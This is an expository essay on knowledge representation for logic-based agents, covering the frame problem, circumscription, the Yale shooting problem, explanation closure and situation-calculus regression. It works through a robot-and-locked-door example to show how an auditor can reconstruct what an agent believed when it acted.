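# How logic-based agents represent change, and what this means for auditing their beliefs

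## What an auditor asks of a logic-based agent

A logic-based agent is a computer program, sometimes in control of a robot, that holds its information about the world as sentences in a formal language and decides what to do by working out what follows from them. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed an early example, the advice taker, which would draw immediate conclusions from a list of premises and carry out any conclusion that was an imperative sentence. He hoped that people could improve the program's behaviour simply by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of its inner workings.

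An auditor is anyone who has to establish after the event why an agent acted as it did. A logic-based agent suits this work because it acts on conclusions that follow from its sentences, so an auditor who has the sentences can draw the conclusions again. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) describes a "Missouri program" that does no searching of its own. It accepts the steps of a proof from an experimenter, checks them, and acts once the proof establishes that it should. An auditor could repeat the same check a year later if the premises were still there. But the agent has to alter its sentences when doors open and close or parcels move, so the sentences an auditor finds today may differ from the ones the agent acted on. How much of the agent's past an auditor can recover therefore depends on how the agent represents change.

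### Sentences and what follows from them

An agent's knowledge base is the set of sentences it holds and reasons from, some of which may be false. A set of sentences entails another sentence if that sentence is true whenever all the sentences in the set are true. Suppose a robot's knowledge base contains "the door to room 2 is unlocked" and "a robot that sets out through an unlocked door arrives in the next room". Together these entail that the robot will arrive in room 2 if it sets out through that door. If the only sentence about the door were "the door is either locked or unlocked", the knowledge base would entail neither that the door is locked nor that it is unlocked, and the robot would have no belief about whether the door is locked.

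An agent that derives only what its premises entail adds no errors through its reasoning, but its premises can still be wrong. This problem came up as soon as McCarthy presented the advice taker. In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel attacked several premises in McCarthy's worked example, a trip from a desk to an airport. He also complained that the example left out time, although the right conclusion depended on when the traveller was at the desk and when the plane left. McCarthy replied that he intended the logic to be faultless but could not guarantee its premises. Both points matter for an audit, because a premise can be true when the agent acquires it but false when the agent uses it, and sound deduction will not reveal the change.

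An agent uses its knowledge base through two operations. The course notes *Knowledge-Based Agents* define "tell" as adding a sentence to the base, and "ask" as returning whether a sentence follows from what is currently in it. In each cycle, the agent tells the base what it has observed, asks it which action to take, tells it that the agent is taking that action, and then acts. The clock then moves on and the cycle repeats. Because each answer depends on what the base contains at the time, an auditor who repeats a query a few cycles later may get a different answer.

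The facts and relations whose truth can change from one cycle to the next, such as "the door is locked", are called fluents. McCarthy and Hayes, who introduced the term into the field, defined a fluent as a function that takes a complete state of the universe at an instant and returns a value, which for a simple fact is true or false. In one of their examples, if a person has a key, the key fits a safe and the person is at the safe, then the safe is open after the person opens it with the key. Having the key, being at the safe and the safe's being open are fluents, so each has an extra argument in the formula for the state in which it holds. The key's fitting the safe has no such argument, because McCarthy and Hayes treat it as fixed.

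*Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an action's ontic effects, which change fluents in the world, from its epistemic effects, which change the agent's beliefs. Reading a thermometer has only epistemic effects. Deleting a file changes both the world and the agent's beliefs, because the agent can foresee the result. Other agents or nature can also cause exogenous events, which the agent does not automatically learn about, so its knowledge base can stop matching the world.

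### A robot and a door

A small example shows the gap. A robot stands in room 1 with no parcel. The door to room 2 is unlocked, but the robot has no belief about the door. Six things then happen.

| Step | What happens | The door in fact | The robot's belief about the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The robot stands in room 1 | Unlocked | None |
| 1 | The robot senses the door as unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
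| 2 | The robot picks up a parcel | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| 3 | A person locks the door, unseen by the robot | Locked | Unlocked |
| 4 | The robot tries to go to room 2 and stays where it is | Locked | Unlocked, at the moment it sets out |
| 5 | The robot senses the door as locked | Locked | Locked |
| 6 | The person tells the robot that the door was locked at step 3 | Locked | Locked, and locked since step 3 |

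In the terms of Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, the sensing at steps 1 and 5 and the conversation at step 6 have only epistemic effects, though the robot learns about the past from the conversation. Picking up the parcel changes the world and the robot's beliefs together. The locking of the door is an exogenous event, which changes the world but leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged.

Step 5 shows why an agent cannot keep its beliefs up to date only by adding sentences. The knowledge base already contains "the door is unlocked". If the robot merely adds "the door is locked", the knowledge base becomes contradictory, and in classical logic a contradictory set of sentences entails every sentence, true or false. The agent needs a way to represent that the door was unlocked and is now locked, and there are three main ways to do this.

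A logic-based agent can index every fact by the history of actions, so that "unlocked after sensing" and "locked after sensing, lifting and trying to leave" are separate sentences that do not conflict. *Logic, Probability and Action* (Belle, 2020) surveys a formalism of this kind, in which a fluent always takes a sequence of actions as its last argument. The agent can instead overwrite its knowledge base after each action, so that the base describes only the latest state. Belle reports the argument that this suits long-lived robots better. A third option is to keep a list of dated events and work out from them which facts hold at any time.

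### Four questions about step 4

Suppose that the parcel was urgent and someone wants to know why the robot walked up to a locked door with it. The auditor arrives after step 6. "What did the robot know about the door?" sounds like a single question, but it can mean any of four:

1. What was true at step 4?
2. What did the agent believe at step 4?
3. What does the agent now believe about step 4?
4. Which observation or action produced the belief?

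In the example, the door was locked and the robot was in room 1 holding a parcel. An auditor may need an outside source to establish what was true. Here, the person with the key can vouch for the state of the lock, which the robot could not have determined from its own memory before the two spoke.

At step 4, the robot believed the door was unlocked. It had sensed this at step 1 and had received no evidence to the contrary since.

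The robot now believes that the door was locked at step 4. The person has told it that the locking happened at step 3, and it knows of nobody who unlocked the door before the sensor found it locked at step 5. If the auditor had asked one step earlier, the answer would have been less definite, because the sensor reading fits a key turned just after the robot's attempt as well as one turned just before it. To rule out the later time, the robot would need to have noticed that it had not moved, and to hold a rule that trips through unlocked doors succeed. The answer also depends on belief revision, which is how the agent handles conflicts between old and new information. *Timed Epistemic Knowledge Bases for Social Networks (Extended Version)* (2017) distinguishes "conservative" agents, which reject any new belief that contradicts their present ones, from "susceptible" agents, which always accept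 it. A conservative robot might still believe after step 6 that the door was unlocked at step 4.

The belief the robot held at step 4 came from the sensing at step 1 and the assumption that picking up a parcel, as the robot did at step 2, does not lock doors. (The problem of stating such assumptions in general, without listing every case, is called the frame problem.) The robot's current belief about step 4 comes from the person's report at step 6. An auditor who asks for "the source" therefore has to specify which of these beliefs is meant. Some designs store the source with the belief. In the reasoning system of *Nonmonotonic Reasoning as a Temporal Activity* (2014), every expression in the belief set has a time stamp and a "from-list" that records how it got there. For a derived expression, the list gives the time stamps of the premises and the name of the inference rule.

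### Why the decision turns on what the agent believed then

The robot made the trip because of what it believed about the lock, although the trip failed because of the lock's actual state. If the person had never touched the door, the robot would still have set out at step 4. If the robot had believed that the door was locked, a sensible program would have had it wait or call for someone with a key. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues state the general principle that the actions an agent decides on depend on its beliefs, and therefore on its earlier observations, rather than directly on the state of the system, which the agent may not know.

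Knowing what the robot believed at the time also helps the auditor look for the fault in the right place. If the knowledge base at step 4 entailed that the door was unlocked, the choice to go was reasonable but rested on a false premise, and the remedy is better information, such as a second look at the door before leaving or a message from the lock. If the knowledge base entailed that the door was locked and the robot went anyway, something is wrong with the rules by which it selects actions, and better sensors would not help. A belief can be false because it went out of date, as the robot's did, or because it was wrong from the start. In a driving scenario from *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023), for example, an automated vehicle perceives a red car as blue. The two cases look alike at the moment of decision, so the auditor needs the source of the belief to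 tell them apart.

An agent can be at fault even when its action fitted its beliefs. Three steps had passed since the robot last sensed the door, and people in the building carry keys, so it arguably should have checked again. That criticism concerns how the robot formed its belief and how long it relied on it, and an auditor can make it only after establishing what the belief was.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a preprint on software agents built from language models, says that an auditor asks what an agent believed when it made a given decision. Querying the agent's current beliefs doesn't answer this. If the auditor asks the robot after step 6 whether the door was locked at step 4, the robot answers yes, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that it knowingly walked into a locked door. Banu points out that a model with a single time line can't distinguish a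 change in the world after the decision from a later correction to the agent's information about the past, since in both cases the agent now holds the opposite of what it held before. If the person had locked the door at step 5, after the robot's attempt, the robot's belief at step 4 that the door was unlocked would have been true. In fact it was false, and the robot learned this two steps later. The argument needs no experiment, since it follows from what a single time line can express.

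The current knowledge base is also inadequate for a more general reason, as a second robot shows. This robot sees the person lock the door at step 3 but sets off for room 2 anyway, because its rules for selecting actions are flawed. Like the first robot, it gets nowhere, senses that the door is locked and hears from the person that it was locked at step 3. If both knowledge bases hold only sentences about the world, they are identical after step 6: the robot is in room 1, it has the parcel, and the door has been locked since step 3. Every query then gets the same answer from both robots. But at step 4 the first robot believed the door was unlocked, and it needs fresher information, while the second believed the door was locked, and it needs its rules repaired. Any method the auditor applies to the current base must return the same verdict on both robots, so it is wrong about at least one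 of them.

The agent is no better placed than the auditor, because, as the textbook section *Agents and Environments* explains, it has direct access only to its present percepts and what it has remembered, not to its entire history. To answer questions about its past beliefs, it must have stored something for the purpose. It could store the beliefs themselves. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* defines a belief history as a finite sequence of beliefs, from which the auditor would read off the entry for step 4. Or the agent could store what it learned and when it learned it. The agents of *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) keep facts of the form observed(*c*, *a*[*t′*], *t*), meaning that the agent observed at time *t* that agent *c* had performed action *a* at time *t′*. In one example, an agent becomes aware at time 6 that another agent requested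 a resource from it at time 1. The robot would record its conversation as the locking of the door, with *t′* = 3 and *t* = 6. The auditor could then ignore everything with a *t* later than 4, which would exclude the person's report.

This leaves a set of observations, from which the auditor still has to derive the robot's beliefs. The robot had made no fresh observation of the door at step 4, so the auditor must combine the reading from step 1 with the rule that carries it forward. *Timed Epistemic Knowledge Bases for Social Networks* gives a similar example, in which a user's location can be derived only by combining facts from several times. The rules matter as much as the observations. If an engineer has since changed the robot's door rule so that a reading expires after two steps, applying the new rule to the old observations would wrongly imply that the robot had no belief about the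 door at step 4, and the auditor would misunderstand why it set out for room 2.

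## The frame problem

People assume without noticing that picking up a parcel does not lock doors, but a logic-based agent must get each such assumption from some sentence. *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), a draft abstract for a workshop, describes the difficulty as giving rules for the effects of actions without having to state all the fluents that don't change.

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the problem in 1969 while trying to prove that a person could get into conversation with someone by looking up their telephone number and dialling it. Their premises stated that the caller had a telephone and a phone book, that the other person was at home, and what looking up and dialling a number achieve. The conclusion did not follow, because the premises did not rule out that looking up the number would make the telephone disappear or send the other person out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes repaired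 the proof by adding that looking up a number does not affect whether the caller has a telephone or whether the other person is at home, but they considered the repair ad hoc.

### One missing axiom

The robot's parcel raises the same difficulty. Let do(*a*, *s*) stand for the situation that results from performing action *a* in situation *s*. An effect axiom states what an action changes, and the one for picking things up is:

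Holding(*x*, do(pickup(*x*), *s*))

In words, the robot is holding *x* after it picks *x* up. If S2 is the situation after step 2, the axiom entails Holding(parcel, S2). At step 3 the person locks the door, which produces the situation S3 = do(lock(door), S2). The robot is obviously still holding the parcel, but the axiom does not entail this, because the axiom could be true while Holding(parcel, S3) is false. That would happen in a building where turning a key makes every robot drop what it is carrying. A robot there would still hold an object just after picking it up, as the axiom requires. An effect axiom for locking, Locked(*d*, do(lock(*d*), *s*)), would not help, because it concerns only the door.

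The missing sentence is a frame axiom, which states that an action leaves a fluent as it was:

Holding(*x*, *s*) → Holding(*x*, do(lock(*d*), *s*))

If the robot is holding *x*, then it is still holding *x* after someone locks door *d*. This axiom covers only locking doors, so the robot needs another for switching on a light, another for opening a window, and so on. It also needs axioms for fluents that are false, since nothing so far rules out a robot with empty grippers acquiring a parcel when someone locks a door.

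Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, estimate that *A* actions and *F* fluents require about 2 × *A* × *F* frame axioms. The factor of 2 is needed because each fluent may be true or false before the action. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, that makes 200,000 frame axioms. If each action changed five fluents, about 500 effect axioms would describe every change, but nearly all of the 200,000 frame axioms would still be needed to describe what each action leaves unchanged.

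Engineers also have to think about each frame axiom they write. Brachman and Levesque point out that dropping one object leaves other objects unbroken, but leaves the dropped object unbroken only if that object isn't fragile. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, adds that many frame axioms are implausible when several agents are acting. For example, an axiom that people stay where they are while someone looks up their number can be false, because they may go out in the meantime.

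### Writing the axioms and using them

A shorter list of axioms would not necessarily make the agent faster. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the representational frame problem, the effort of specifying what actions leave unchanged, from the inferential frame problem, the effort of computing it. In his example, a nephew pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it. To prove that the tea killed her, a reasoner must prove that she was alive when she drank it. The premises state only that she was alive at the start, so the reasoner must infer that she was still alive after the milk was mixed in. In a longer story, it would have to repeat this inference for each fact it needed and each situation along the way. A robot that has performed 50 actions and needs the current values of all 1,000 fluents could face 50,000 such steps, most of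 which show only that a value has not changed.

Successor state axioms, one per fluent, solve the representational frame problem but not the inferential one. Thielscher proposed state update axioms, which compute all the changes an action makes at once, to address both.

Most programs take a more direct approach, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy (*The Frame Problem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The program updates the parts of its stored description that the action changes and leaves the rest alone. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, without any computation about the colour of the teapot. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's stored location for the spoon is now wrong.

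The spoon is an example of the ramification problem, which is how to represent and reason about an action's indirect effects. The lecture slides *Actions and Change* give the similar case of a pen that moves when someone moves the briefcase containing it. They also describe the qualification problem, which is how to specify everything that must be true for an action to work. A person can shoot a gun unless it is jammed or is a water gun, and the list of exceptions has no natural end. McCarthy and Hayes had already noticed this problem with their telephone plan, which would fail if someone had torn the page out of the phone book or the phone system was out of order. The robot's rule for going to room 2 mentions the lock but not the battery. If the door had been unlocked and the battery flat, the trip would have failed even though the robot was right about the door, and an auditor would have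 to look for the fault in the conditions the rule left out.

### Assuming that little changes

Since most actions leave most things unchanged, an obvious alternative to the 200,000 axioms is one general rule that facts persist unless something interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common sense law of inertia, and explains that classical logic has trouble with it because a new premise never removes an old conclusion. The rule has an open-ended set of exceptions, and each new exception has to remove the conclusion that a fact persisted. Researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion.

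McCarthy proposed stating the rule in terms of abnormality. If a fact holds in a situation and is not abnormal with respect to the event that happens there, it still holds afterwards. A technique called circumscription then minimizes abnormalities. A model here is a complete way things could go that makes all the axioms true. It is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. A reasoner may draw a conclusion if it is true in every minimal model.

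Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a small story that became known as the Yale shooting problem. It has four axioms:

1. A person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting the person with a loaded gun kills them, and is therefore abnormal with respect to their being alive.
4. Facts that are not abnormal with respect to an event persist through it.

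Someone loads the gun, waits and then shoots. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should still be loaded and the person should die. The axioms have a minimal model in which this happens, but they also have another minimal model.

| Moment | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alive | Alive |
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
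| After shooting | Dead, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| The only abnormality | Shooting ends the person's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

A reasoner reaches the expected model by working forwards in time and assuming at each event that as little as possible is abnormal. Loading doesn't harm the person, and waiting affects neither the person nor the gun, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and the shot is the abnormal event. The reasoner reaches the unwanted model by working backwards from the assumption that the shot is normal. The person then survives, so the gun cannot be loaded when it is fired. Since it was loaded just before the wait, the wait must have unloaded it.

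Every model has at least one abnormality. If nothing were abnormal, the person would still be alive and the gun still loaded at the time of the shot, and the third axiom would then make the shot abnormal. Each of the two models has exactly one abnormality, so both are minimal. Circumscription therefore implies only that the person is either alive or dead at the end of the story. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in two other nonmonotonic logics, so the problem was not specific to circumscription.

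The robot's trip has the same structure. The unlocked door corresponds to the loaded gun, picking up the parcel to waiting, going to room 2 to shooting, and being in room 1 to being alive. In one minimal model, the robot goes through the door and reaches room 2. In the other, picking up the parcel somehow locks the door, and the robot stays in room 1. If the robot relied on minimisation alone and included the planned trip in its reasoning, it could not conclude that the door would be unlocked when it set out. The robot did stay in room 1, as in the second model, but because a person locked the door with a key, which happens in neither model.

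Shoham proposed preferring the models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, which selects the one where the person dies. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this fits the story, but objected that the preference now determined the answer, and that the logic merely encoded a conclusion justified on other grounds. They also noted that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. A preference for late changes is also risky for an auditor. Suppose the person locked the door at step 3, but the auditor has only the robot's two readings, unlocked at step 1 and locked at step 5. The preference would place the locking just before the second reading, after the robot had set out.

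### Listing what could have caused a change

Andrew Haas suggested a different approach in 1987, which Schubert developed and named explanation closure. Instead of listing what each action leaves alone, the engineer lists, for each kind of change, the actions that can produce it. Schubert's main example fits the parcel:

If the robot holds *x* in *s* but not in do(*a*, *s*), then *a* is the action of putting *x* down or dropping it.

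Suppose the robot was no longer holding the parcel after the person locked the door. It was holding the parcel before, so by this axiom the locking must have been an act of putting down or dropping. But under other axioms in the knowledge base, locking, putting down and dropping are different actions. This is a contradiction, so the robot is still holding the parcel. The proof uses only classical logic and doesn't require a preference among models.

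Brachman and Levesque show that closure axioms also serve as frame axioms. The one above is equivalent to saying that if the robot holds *x*, and the action is neither putting *x* down nor dropping it, the robot still holds *x*. This one sentence covers every action that doesn't make the robot let go of *x*. Each fluent needs two such axioms, one for becoming true and one for becoming false, so 1,000 fluents need 2,000 axioms instead of 200,000. The axioms stay short as long as few actions affect each fluent. Schubert concedes that he can't prove that this holds in general, since it depends on how people naturally describe the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this dependence with the "fridgeon", a particle that exists at a time when his fridge is switched on. Flipping the switch makes every particle in the universe become a fridgeon or stop being one. An engineer who chooses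 a robot's fluents can leave out ones like this.

Closure axioms also let the agent remain undecided where minimisation would force a conclusion. Suppose the robot drops a vase, which will break if it is fragile, and the knowledge base does not specify whether it is. Given a closure axiom that only dropping breaks things, the agent correctly concludes neither that the vase broke nor that it survived. Minimisation would treat the breakage as an avoidable change, and the agent would conclude that the vase is intact and therefore not fragile. The same closure axiom lets an auditor reason from a change back to its cause, which auditors often have to do. If the auditor knows that the vase was whole before some unidentified action and broken after it, the axiom entails that the action was dropping the vase.

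The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved. But explanation closure works only if the engineer has listed every possible cause of a change. Schubert offered it mainly for predictable worlds cut off from outside causes, and he saw no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents. In Brachman and Levesque's version, the agent must also know of every action, and the person with the key violates that condition.

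### Reading silence in a log

Suppose the robot keeps a log of what it does and senses. By step 4, the log has three entries: at step 1 the robot sensed that the door was unlocked, at step 2 it picked up a parcel, and at step 4 it set out for room 2. There is no entry for step 3. The door was locked at step 4, but an auditor might wrongly conclude that it was still unlocked, reasoning that an unlocked door becomes locked only if someone locks it and that the log contains no locking.

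The auditor's frame assumption has two parts. The first is that the log includes every action that could have affected the lock. This is false here because the robot logs only its own actions and observations, and it did not see the person turn the key. The second is that the model lists every action that can lock a door. This can be false even when the log is complete. Suppose the door had a latch that locked it whenever anyone pushed it shut, but the engineer's effect axiom for pushing a door shut listed only that the door ended up closed. The auditor would not treat the entry "person pushes door shut" as affecting the lock, and would reach the same false conclusion.

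The sensor reading at step 5 contradicts the inference that the door stayed unlocked, but it doesn't show whether the log is missing an event, the model is missing an effect or the sensor is wrong. An auditor who trusts the sensor and the closure axiom can infer that someone locked the door between steps 1 and 5, and can look for a record from the lock or a witness. An auditor who doubts the axiom should test the latch. If someone had unlocked the door again before step 5, the two readings would have agreed and nothing in the log would have prompted either inquiry. It is safer to report that the door was unlocked at step 4 *provided that* nobody locked it without the log recording it and no logged action had an effect on the lock that the model omits.

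The lack of a logged change is much better evidence of what the robot believed than of what actually happened, because the robot made the same frame assumption as the auditor. If the log contains everything the robot observed, an auditor who concludes from it that the door was unlocked at step 4 has correctly identified the robot's belief, even though the door was locked.

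## The situation calculus: facts indexed by the history of actions

The robot's actual actions on its trip and the actions in its log form two lists that differ by one entry, the turning of the key at step 3. The situation calculus, a way of writing sentences in classical logic, indexes every fluent by such a list, so an auditor can ask the same question about both lists and see exactly where the answers differ.

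### Situations are histories

McCarthy and Hayes took a situation to be the complete state of the universe at an instant. In a 1997 debate in the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change*, Ray Reiter, the logician who gave the calculus its present form, defined it instead as a finite sequence of actions, adding, "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history." Hayes replied that Reiter had kept the old name for a different thing. Reiter's meaning suits an audit better because it records how an agent reached its current state. Two robots standing in room 1 beside an unlocked door may be in the same state, but if one never left and the other went to room 2 and came back, they are in different situations.

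The constant S0 stands for the initial situation, before any action. The example has only one door, so "lock" can be short for lock(door). The first four steps give four situations:

- S1 = do(sense, S0)
- S2 = do(pickup(parcel), S1)
- S3 = do(lock, S2)
- S4 = do(go(2), S3)

In full, S4 is do(go(2), do(lock, do(pickup(parcel), do(sense, S0)))), with the oldest action innermost. The sequence includes the person turning the key as well as the robot's own actions. Hayes had complained that the calculus described a world in which only the robot moves. Reiter answered that a history may contain anyone's actions, such as a dog eating the sandwich the robot was supposed to fetch.

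A few axioms about situations hold in every domain. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, compares them to the axioms for the natural numbers, with S0 in place of zero and a different successor for each action. Two situations are equal only if the same actions produced them in the same order. No situation comes before S0. A situation comes before do(*a*, *s*) exactly when it is *s* or comes before *s*. Every situation can be reached from S0 by a finite sequence of actions. Together these axioms arrange the situations in a tree, with a branch from each situation for every action. The branches never merge, so only one sequence of actions leads from S0 to any given situation.

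### What a basic action theory contains

An engineer describes a domain by writing a basic action theory. It consists of the general axioms about situations, a description of S0, one precondition axiom for each action, one successor state axiom for each fluent, and axioms that give different actions different names. Basic action theories are still the standard starting point. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) uses them to study progression, in which the agent updates its description of the world after each action.

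A precondition axiom gives the exact conditions under which someone can perform an action. For the lock it might be:

Poss(lock, *s*) ↔ ¬Locked(*s*)

Here ↔ means "if and only if" and ¬ means "not", so a person can lock the door exactly when it is not already locked. The axiom leaves out lost keys and jammed bolts. Soutchanski acknowledges that the approach ignores minor qualifications and assumes the engineer has stated every precondition that matters.

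A situation is executable if each action in it was possible when its turn came. In Soutchanski's example, a student named Bill registers for a course, drops it and then drops it again. The theory entails that this sequence is not executable, because Bill is no longer registered when he tries to drop the course a second time. An auditor can run the same test on a log before asking any questions about the robot. If the log shows two lock actions in a row, either an unlock action is missing from it or the precondition axiom is wrong.

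It is better to let the robot attempt a trip in any situation and to make an unlocked door one of the conditions for success. If the engineer instead made it a precondition of go(2), the robot's attempt to go to room 2, then S4 would not be executable. The theory would treat step 4, the step under audit, as impossible even though it happened.

### Deriving a successor state axiom

Reiter's solution to the frame problem merges effect axioms with the closure axioms of Haas and Schubert. For the lock there are four sentences to merge, in which → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and":

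1. *a* = lock → Locked(do(*a*, *s*))
2. *a* = unlock → ¬Locked(do(*a*, *s*))
3. ¬Locked(*s*) ∧ Locked(do(*a*, *s*)) → *a* = lock
4. Locked(*s*) ∧ ¬Locked(do(*a*, *s*)) → *a* = unlock

Suppose the door is locked after *a*. If it was unlocked before, then *a* must be lock, by sentence 3. If it was locked before, then *a* cannot be unlock, because the door would then be unlocked after *a*, by sentence 2. So either *a* is lock, or the door was already locked and *a* is not unlock.

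The argument also runs in the other direction. If *a* is lock, the door is locked afterwards by sentence 1. If the door was locked and *a* is not unlock, it stays locked, since by sentence 4 only unlocking could have changed it. One successor state axiom therefore does the work of all four sentences (∨ means "or"):

Locked(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = lock ∨ (Locked(*s*) ∧ *a* ≠ unlock)

The general form for a fluent *F* is:

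*F*(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*x*, *a*, *s*) ∨ (*F*(*x*, *s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*x*, *a*, *s*))

The formula γ⁺ collects all the conditions under which *a* makes *F* true, and γ⁻ collects all those under which *a* makes it false. These conditions can depend on the situation as well as the action. In *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, De Giacomo and Levesque give an axiom by which an object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, if the action was exploding a bomb near it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it.

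The derivation depends on several assumptions. The most demanding is causal completeness, which, as with explanation closure, requires the engineer to have listed every cause of a change. Sentences 3 and 4 state this assumption for the lock. Different names must also stand for different actions. If "pickup" could be another name for "lock", the axiom would not entail that lifting a parcel leaves the door as it was. Finally, no action may make a fluent both true and false in the same circumstances, because the effect axioms would then contradict each other.

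Soutchanski adds that Reiter's method requires actions to have definite outcomes and happen one at a time, and that the engineer must work out indirect effects in advance. For the pen in the briefcase, the engineer must list moving the briefcase as one of the things that can change the pen's location. Soutchanski concludes that the method solves the frame problem only "sometimes", repeating the qualification in the title of Reiter's 1991 paper, which introduced the method.

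Where the method applies, an engineer writes *F* + *A* axioms for *F* fluents and *A* actions, so the earlier domain of 1,000 fluents and 100 actions needs 1,100 axioms instead of 200,000. This count excludes the axioms stating that different action names refer to different actions. Their number grows with the square of *A*, and 100 actions give 4,950 pairs of names, but a program can generate these axioms because writing them requires no knowledge of the domain.

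The robot needs two more successor state axioms:

Holding(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = pickup(*x*) ∨ (Holding(*x*, *s*) ∧ *a* ≠ putdown(*x*) ∧ *a* ≠ drop(*x*))

At(*r*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ (*a* = go(*r*) ∧ ¬Locked(*s*)) ∨ (At(*r*, *s*) ∧ ¬∃*r′* (*r′* ≠ *r* ∧ *a* = go(*r′*) ∧ ¬Locked(*s*)))

The symbol ∃ means "there is". In words, the robot is in room *r* after an action if it set out for *r* and the door was unlocked, or if it was already in *r* and did not get through the door to another room. The condition on the lock applies to *s*, the situation in which the robot sets out, so turning the key after the robot has gone through makes no difference. The whole example has three fluents and seven kinds of action (sense, pickup, putdown, drop, lock, unlock and go). It takes ten axioms of these two kinds, whereas explicit frame axioms would number about 42.

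### Regression, step by step

The projection problem is to decide whether a sentence holds after a given sequence of actions. Regression solves it by working backwards. The left side of a successor state axiom describes a fluent after an action, and the right side uses only facts from before that action. Replacing the left side with the right side removes the last action from the question, and a program can repeat this until the question refers only to the initial situation, S0.

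"Is the robot in room 2 after step 4?" becomes At(2, S4). Over the full history, regression goes as follows:

1. The last action is go(2). The axiom for At turns the question into ¬Locked(S3) ∨ At(2, S3): either the door was unlocked after step 3, or the robot was in room 2 already. The rest of the axiom drops out, because go(2) cannot take the robot to any room but 2.
2. The action before that is lock. By the axiom for Locked, the door is locked in S3, so ¬Locked(S3) is false. Locking a door does not move the robot, so At(2, S3) becomes At(2, S2).
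3. Picking up a parcel does not move the robot either, which leaves At(2, S1).
4. Sensing the door leaves At(2, S0).

The robot started in room 1, so At(2, S0) is false and the answer is no.

The robot's log has no locking in it. Its last situation is do(go(2), S2), and the question becomes At(2, do(go(2), S2)):

1. Removing go(2) gives ¬Locked(S2) ∨ At(2, S2).
2. Picking up the parcel changes neither the lock nor the robot's room, which gives ¬Locked(S1) ∨ At(2, S1).
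3. Sensing changes neither, which gives ¬Locked(S0) ∨ At(2, S0).

The door was unlocked at the start, so this time the answer is yes. Both runs used the same axioms and initial situation, but one missing entry reversed the answer, and nothing in the second calculation indicates a mistake.

The regression theorem guarantees that the procedure is sound. As Belle states it, a basic action theory entails a sentence about a later situation if and only if the description of S0, together with the axioms stating that different action names refer to different actions, entails the regressed sentence. This last step does not need the general axioms about situations, one of which is hard for a theorem prover to use because it quantifies over all properties of situations.

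The theorem covers only regressable sentences. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), which extends regression to sentences about an agent's obligations, defines a sentence as regressable if all its situation terms start from S0 and it does not quantify over situations or compare them. A program can then tell from each term which actions to remove. Even for these sentences, regression steps back through every action, relevant or not, and in the worst case the formula grows exponentially with the number of actions.

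Demolombe, Herzig and Varzinczak (2003), in *Regression in Modal Logic*, point out that the successor state axioms in Reiter's later work leave out preconditions, so anyone using them has to check by hand that each action was possible. Suppose an engineer makes an unlocked door a precondition of go and simplifies the axiom for At so that go(*r*) always puts the robot in *r*. Regression over the full history would then place the robot in room 2, even though the theory also entails that it could not have made the trip. An auditor should test whether a history is executable before relying on answers about it.

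### Using what the robot sensed

The "yes" answer from the robot's log relied on the door being unlocked in S0. An outsider might know this, but the robot did not, because it started with no belief about the door. Its own description of S0 entails neither Locked(S0) nor ¬Locked(S0), so regression over its list of actions would leave the question unanswered.

De Giacomo and Levesque therefore store sensor readings in the history alongside the actions. The reading after each action becomes an extra premise, and regression can stop when it reaches a situation whose reading determines the answer. At S1 the sensor showed an unlocked door, so ¬Locked(S1) is true, and the robot's history entails that it will reach room 2. An auditor who has only a list of actions cannot reproduce this prediction unless the robot's initial description included the lock.

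Stored readings also help an auditor place the missing locking. Regression over the robot's log turns the locked reading at step 5 into Locked(S0) and the unlocked one at step 1 into ¬Locked(S0), which cannot both be true. The auditor can then insert a locking at each possible place and regress again:

| Where the auditor inserts the locking | Door at step 5 | Robot's room at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
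| Between sensing and picking up the parcel | Locked | 1 |
| Between picking up the parcel and setting out | Locked | 1 |
| Between setting out and sensing again | Locked | 2 |

All three histories are consistent with both door readings. If the robot also recorded at step 5 that it was in room 1, only the first two remain possible. The auditor still doesn't know which of them happened, but in both the door was locked when the robot set out. Soutchanski made the general point in the 1997 debate that a robot whose action fails can sometimes infer the cause by examining the list of its actions so far.

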